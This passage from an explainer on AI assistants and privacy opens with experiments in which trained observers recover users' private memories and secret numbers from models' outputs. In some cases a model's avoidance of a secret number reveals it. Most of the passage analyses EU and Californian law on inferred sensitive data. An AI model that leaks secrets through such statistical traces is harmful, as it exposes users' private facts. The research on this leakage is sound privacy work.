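It is also unclear how much of the trained observer's advantage comes from traces that no reader could see. DeepSeek-R1 was not asked to look for hints, so it could have missed what a request for a refrigerator implied even if the request contained no hidden statistical traces. A reader asked to make inferences might have closed part of the gap. The observer had also been trained on the same person's memories, and someone investigating a stranger would seldom have such a good list of possibilities.

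The traces were much stronger for secret numbers. Fairoze and colleagues told eight models to keep a number private and gave them harmless tasks, some of which produced many other numbers. In the best case, a trained observer recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is probably because a model avoids writing the secret number, so the number's absence from the output reveals it.

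Firmer instructions could make this worse. An observer guessed 5% of Opus's digits correctly when Opus had a one-line request for privacy, below the 10% expected by chance, but 64% when it had a long formal policy. This result may not apply to personal memories, because a model can avoid one number much more consistently than it can avoid everything connected with adoption.

A word filter can't remove traces like these. Removing them would require the model's replies to be about equally likely whatever the secret was, as in differential privacy. Fairoze and colleagues think developers could train a model to meet this requirement when the secret is a short number, but don't know how to do it for secrets in ordinary language. Huang and colleagues proposed withholding memories that a task doesn't need. This would keep traces of the adoption books out of the productivity email, but an assistant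 ordering the user's lunch would still have to know about the diet.

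## European and Californian law on inferred sensitive data

When an AI assistant orders lunch to suit a user's diet, the diet may suggest an illness or a religion that the user has never mentioned. European law restricts what companies may do with such evidence, while Californian law lets consumers ask what a company has inferred about them. Neither offers much protection against a colleague who privately infers the user's illness or religion.

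### What the GDPR protects

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable, even without a name, if the company holding the data "or another person" could single them out by means reasonably likely to be used. AI agents can now cheaply identify some pseudonymous forum users, which makes it harder to call those users' posts anonymous.

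Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation, interests or behaviour. This covers an online shop that predicts what customers will click and an assistant that infers preferences from old chats. Profiling is lawful if the company has a legal basis for it, such as the user's consent.

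Article 9 prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories cover data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. They also cover genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation.

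The GDPR's list of special categories does not include financial data, so an inference that someone is in debt gets only the regulation's ordinary protection. Health data is on the list, even though many people would rather disclose some illnesses than their debts.

Article 9 doesn't specify whether it covers inferred facts. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has answered that question in two cases.

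### A partner's name on a public website

The first case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (CJEU, C-184/20, 2022), arose from a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required the director of an environmental organisation that received public money to declare his private interests, including his partner's name, larger gifts and any recent transaction above €3,000. The ethics commission would publish most of the declaration online. He refused to file one, arguing that publication would violate his privacy and that of the people he had to name.

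The Lithuanian law already barred the commission from publishing sensitive data, but a partner's name is not sensitive in itself. The Lithuanian court pointed out that readers could still use the name to work out someone's sexual orientation.

The CJEU held that publishing the partner's name counted as processing special-category data, even though the sensitive information had to be deduced from it. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or religion, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could be read as requiring a more direct link. The court rejected this distinction, partly because the GDPR defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" a person's health status. It also reasoned that excluding indirect disclosure would defeat the purpose of giving sensitive data extra protection.

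The judges also noted that anyone on the internet could combine the information in the declarations into a detailed picture of a family's private life, for reasons unrelated to corruption. They held that EU law did not allow Lithuania to require online publication of the partner's name or the list of transactions.

By the same logic, an assistant's note that "User lives with Anna" could be special-category data whether the user is a man or a woman, because heterosexuality is also a sexual orientation.

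### Cough medicine on Amazon

The second case, the CJEU's *ND v DR* (C-21/23, 2024), is better known as *Lindenapotheke*, after a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. Customers entered their name, delivery address and details of the product. A rival pharmacist sued to stop the sales until customers could give prior consent to the use of their health data.

The medicines were pharmacy-only but needed no prescription. The German court doubted whether an order reveals anything about the buyer's health, since the buyer might be shopping for somebody else. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes that the CJEU's Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion, had advised against treating the orders as health data.

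The judges disagreed and held that the orders were health data, for these reasons:

- An order links a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person, so someone can deduce information about that person's health.
- The medicine only has to be intended for the customer "with a certain degree of probability".
- It doesn't matter if the information concerns someone else, such as a relative named in the order.
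- It doesn't matter if the conclusion is wrong, or if the pharmacy never meant to draw it.

The pharmacy can still sell the medicines. It may process the orders with explicit consent, or where processing them is necessary to provide healthcare under a contract with a health professional.

### What the judgments imply for a profile

Neither case involved a chatbot or a recommender, but the reasoning extends to both. A shop's record that it showed someone prenatal vitamins is information about that person and can reveal a pregnancy as readily as an order can. A search for insulin storage, or a chatbot's memory that the user avoids gluten, can likewise reveal a health condition. On this reading, Article 9 covers inferences from a system's outputs as well as from its inputs.

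It also makes accuracy much less important in law than in the experiments. If the Australians in the Facebook study had been in the EU, Gemini's many wrong guesses about their party preferences would have counted as data about political opinions, just like the right ones. People can also be harmed when a system wrongly labels them as conservatives or cancer patients.

The CJEU did not say how probable a conclusion has to be. The 55% chance of pregnancy in the prenatal product example would presumably be enough. It is unclear whether a shop that used differential privacy to keep the figure near 5% could argue that such a weak hint reveals nothing.

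CEE Legal Matters' *Processing of special categories of personal data in the pharmaceutical industry* reads *Lindenapotheke* more narrowly, treating context and the ability to draw reliable conclusions as decisive. Context does matter, because a medicine has a known medical use and a brand of biscuit usually doesn't. Requiring reliable conclusions is harder to reconcile with the judgment, which protects information even if it is incorrect and accepts mere probability.

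### The objection that everything becomes sensitive

Almost any record can support some deduction about a person. A surname may suggest ethnic origin, and a shopping basket that never contains pork may suggest a religion. If data counts as sensitive whenever someone could deduce a sensitive fact from it, more data will count as language models improve. A supermarket might then need explicit consent to keep an ordinary receipt, and customers who are asked for consent to everything will stop reading what they agree to.

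An early legal commentary, Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, called the 2022 interpretation very broad and predicted that it would have a significant impact on organisations. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) similarly complains that regulators have interpreted the GDPR as a whole into a "law of everything".

One argument against a narrow rule is that it would be very easy to avoid. A company could delete the word "diabetes" and keep the insulin receipts. In *InferPriv*, a similar deletion made almost no difference when the assistant had the privacy-aware prompt.

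A compromise would be to protect ordinary data only when a company uses them to infer something sensitive. The supermarket could keep its receipts but would need consent to use them to look for pregnant customers. This would remove most of the absurd cases, but it would not protect people from other observers. A recommender that maximises clicks may fill a page with prenatal vitamins even if nobody at the company wanted to know who was pregnant, and a partner who borrows the tablet learns just as much as if someone had. The CJEU's refusal to consider the company's purpose therefore makes more sense for recommendations than for stored receipts.

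The broad reading therefore protects people better, but it needs a minimum threshold. Without one, regulators will in practice choose which of many technical violations to pursue.

### Ads matched to a conversation

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special categories of data. Unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, the ban has no exception for users who consent.

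Whether the ban covers ads in a chatbot depends first on the kind of service. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public at their request. Facebook and Instagram clearly qualify. A chatbot that answers one person privately fits the definition poorly, although a feature for publishing chats might qualify. Classifying a chatbot as a search engine wouldn't by itself bring it under the ban, because the ban mentions only online platforms and the Act treats search engines as a separate category.

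The ad must also be based on profiling. An ad that draws on past chats and memory almost certainly is. An ad matched only to the current chat is less clear-cut. OpenAI could compare it to an ad for bicycle lights in a cycling magazine, which depends on the page and not the reader. But unlike a magazine, an ad system interprets what a particular account holder wants over several turns of conversation, and Article 4(4) doesn't require a lasting record. The comparison weakens as the system relies more on what the user has said about themselves.

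If a parent asks a chatbot for camping meals for a child with coeliac disease, the request is probably health data after *Lindenapotheke*, even though the illness is the child's. If the chatbot is not a platform, the outright ban on using the illness for advertising does not apply, but Article 9 still does, so the provider would need an exception such as explicit consent. Providers' own promises to keep ads away from health topics avoid some of these cases, but they are much easier to change than EU law.

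### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is now revising the GDPR. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a proposal to simplify several digital laws. A leaked draft would have reversed both judgments. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, the draft limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a special category. It would still have protected a statement such as "I am Muslim", but no longer a pattern of visits to a health clinic.

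The Commission dropped this change before publication, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* confirms. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved", according to Newman's (2025) *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

Two other proposals could still weaken the protection of inferred facts. One would have changed the definition of personal data so that information about a person would not necessarily count as personal for a company that couldn't identify them, even if someone else could. This might have put a browser extension that stored ad profiles under random numbers outside the GDPR altogether. The EU's data protection board and supervisor strongly urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

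The other is a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. According to a note from the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it would apply only where a company doesn't aim to process sensitive data but some remain in the material anyway. A developer that can't remove every mention of illness from a billion web pages would clearly benefit. A company whose assistant saves a diagnosis to tailor its replies would have trouble arguing that the exception covers it, but it might succeed if the assistant saved "avoids gluten" and the company had no interest in the reason. The exception would thus make a company's purpose relevant again, although the CJEU had ruled that it was not.

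In *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB welcomes the aim of the exception, subject to conditions. But EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the Commission's changes would weaken protection for explicit and inferred sensitive data, particularly in large and opaque systems.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they would keep the current definition of personal data and allow sensitive data to be used in AI training, with new safeguards. The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*,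 expects Parliament to agree on a text in February. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that, so both judgments apply in full for now.

### California's right to see inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes and similar traits. Consumers may ask a business for the personal information it has collected about them, but the word "collected" made it possible to argue that this right didn't cover inferences the business had drawn itself.

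Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected that argument in Opinion No. 20-303, published in March 2022. A business must disclose an inference that it drew from personal information listed in the Act and used to create a profile. This applies even if the information came from public records that the business wouldn't have to disclose. The business may keep its formula secret, so a shop would have to tell a customer that it had marked her as "probably pregnant" but not how it had calculated this. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, but they normally give such opinions weight.

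California treats sensitive data more leniently than the EU does. Since 2023, consumers have had the right to limit how businesses use their sensitive personal information, but they have to request it. The right doesn't cover data that a business handles without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the consumer. A Californian pharmacy that uses an order for cough medicine only to deliver it can therefore fall outside this rule, while a German pharmacy with the same order is processing health data.

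A 2024 amendment to California's rules clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. State regulations in force since January 2026 require businesses to assess the risks before they process sensitive personal information or use software to infer traits such as health from someone's presence at a clinic, place of worship or other sensitive location.

In 2025 the website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle several allegations by Bonta's office. One was that it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles that suggested a reader already had a diagnosis.

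A right to see inferences works only if the business has recorded them. Dana could ask to see a stored label such as "avoids alcohol", but not her colleagues' suspicions about the reason, which no database contains.

### When the observer is a private person

The GDPR applies to whoever decides why and how to process personal data, but exempts individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes. It covers only automated processing and organised files, so it does not apply to a thought in someone's head.

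| Observer | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|
| A provider that builds a profile | Yes |
| An extension developer who collects the ads people see | Yes, but someone has to discover the collection |
| An advertiser that records who clicked on a revealing ad | Yes |
| A manager who writes "diabetic?" in a personnel file | Yes |
| A colleague who guesses the illness and records nothing | No |
| A partner who notices prenatal vitamins on a shared tablet | No |
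| A person who has an agent compile a dossier and publishes it | Generally yes |
| A person who compiles the same dossier purely for private use | Possibly not |

California's Act leaves a similar gap because it regulates businesses above a certain size, not private individuals. Other laws may help afterwards. For example, an employer who dismisses someone over a suspected illness may break discrimination law, but the employee would have to prove that this was the reason.

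Private dossiers are the most worrying case in the table. The exemption that covers them was meant for address books and family photographs. It did little harm when few people would pay to have a neighbour or former partner investigated, but AI agents have made such investigations cheap.

The law applies more easily to the provider whose system produced the evidence. The GDPR requires companies to process no more personal data than their purpose needs, and in the Lithuanian case the CJEU treated the unlimited number of readers as a reason against publication. A regulator could argue on the same grounds that an assistant shouldn't mention medical supplies to a conference organiser when asking for a refrigerator would be enough. The provider could answer that the user read the message and chose to send it. Neither judgment settles who would be responsible.
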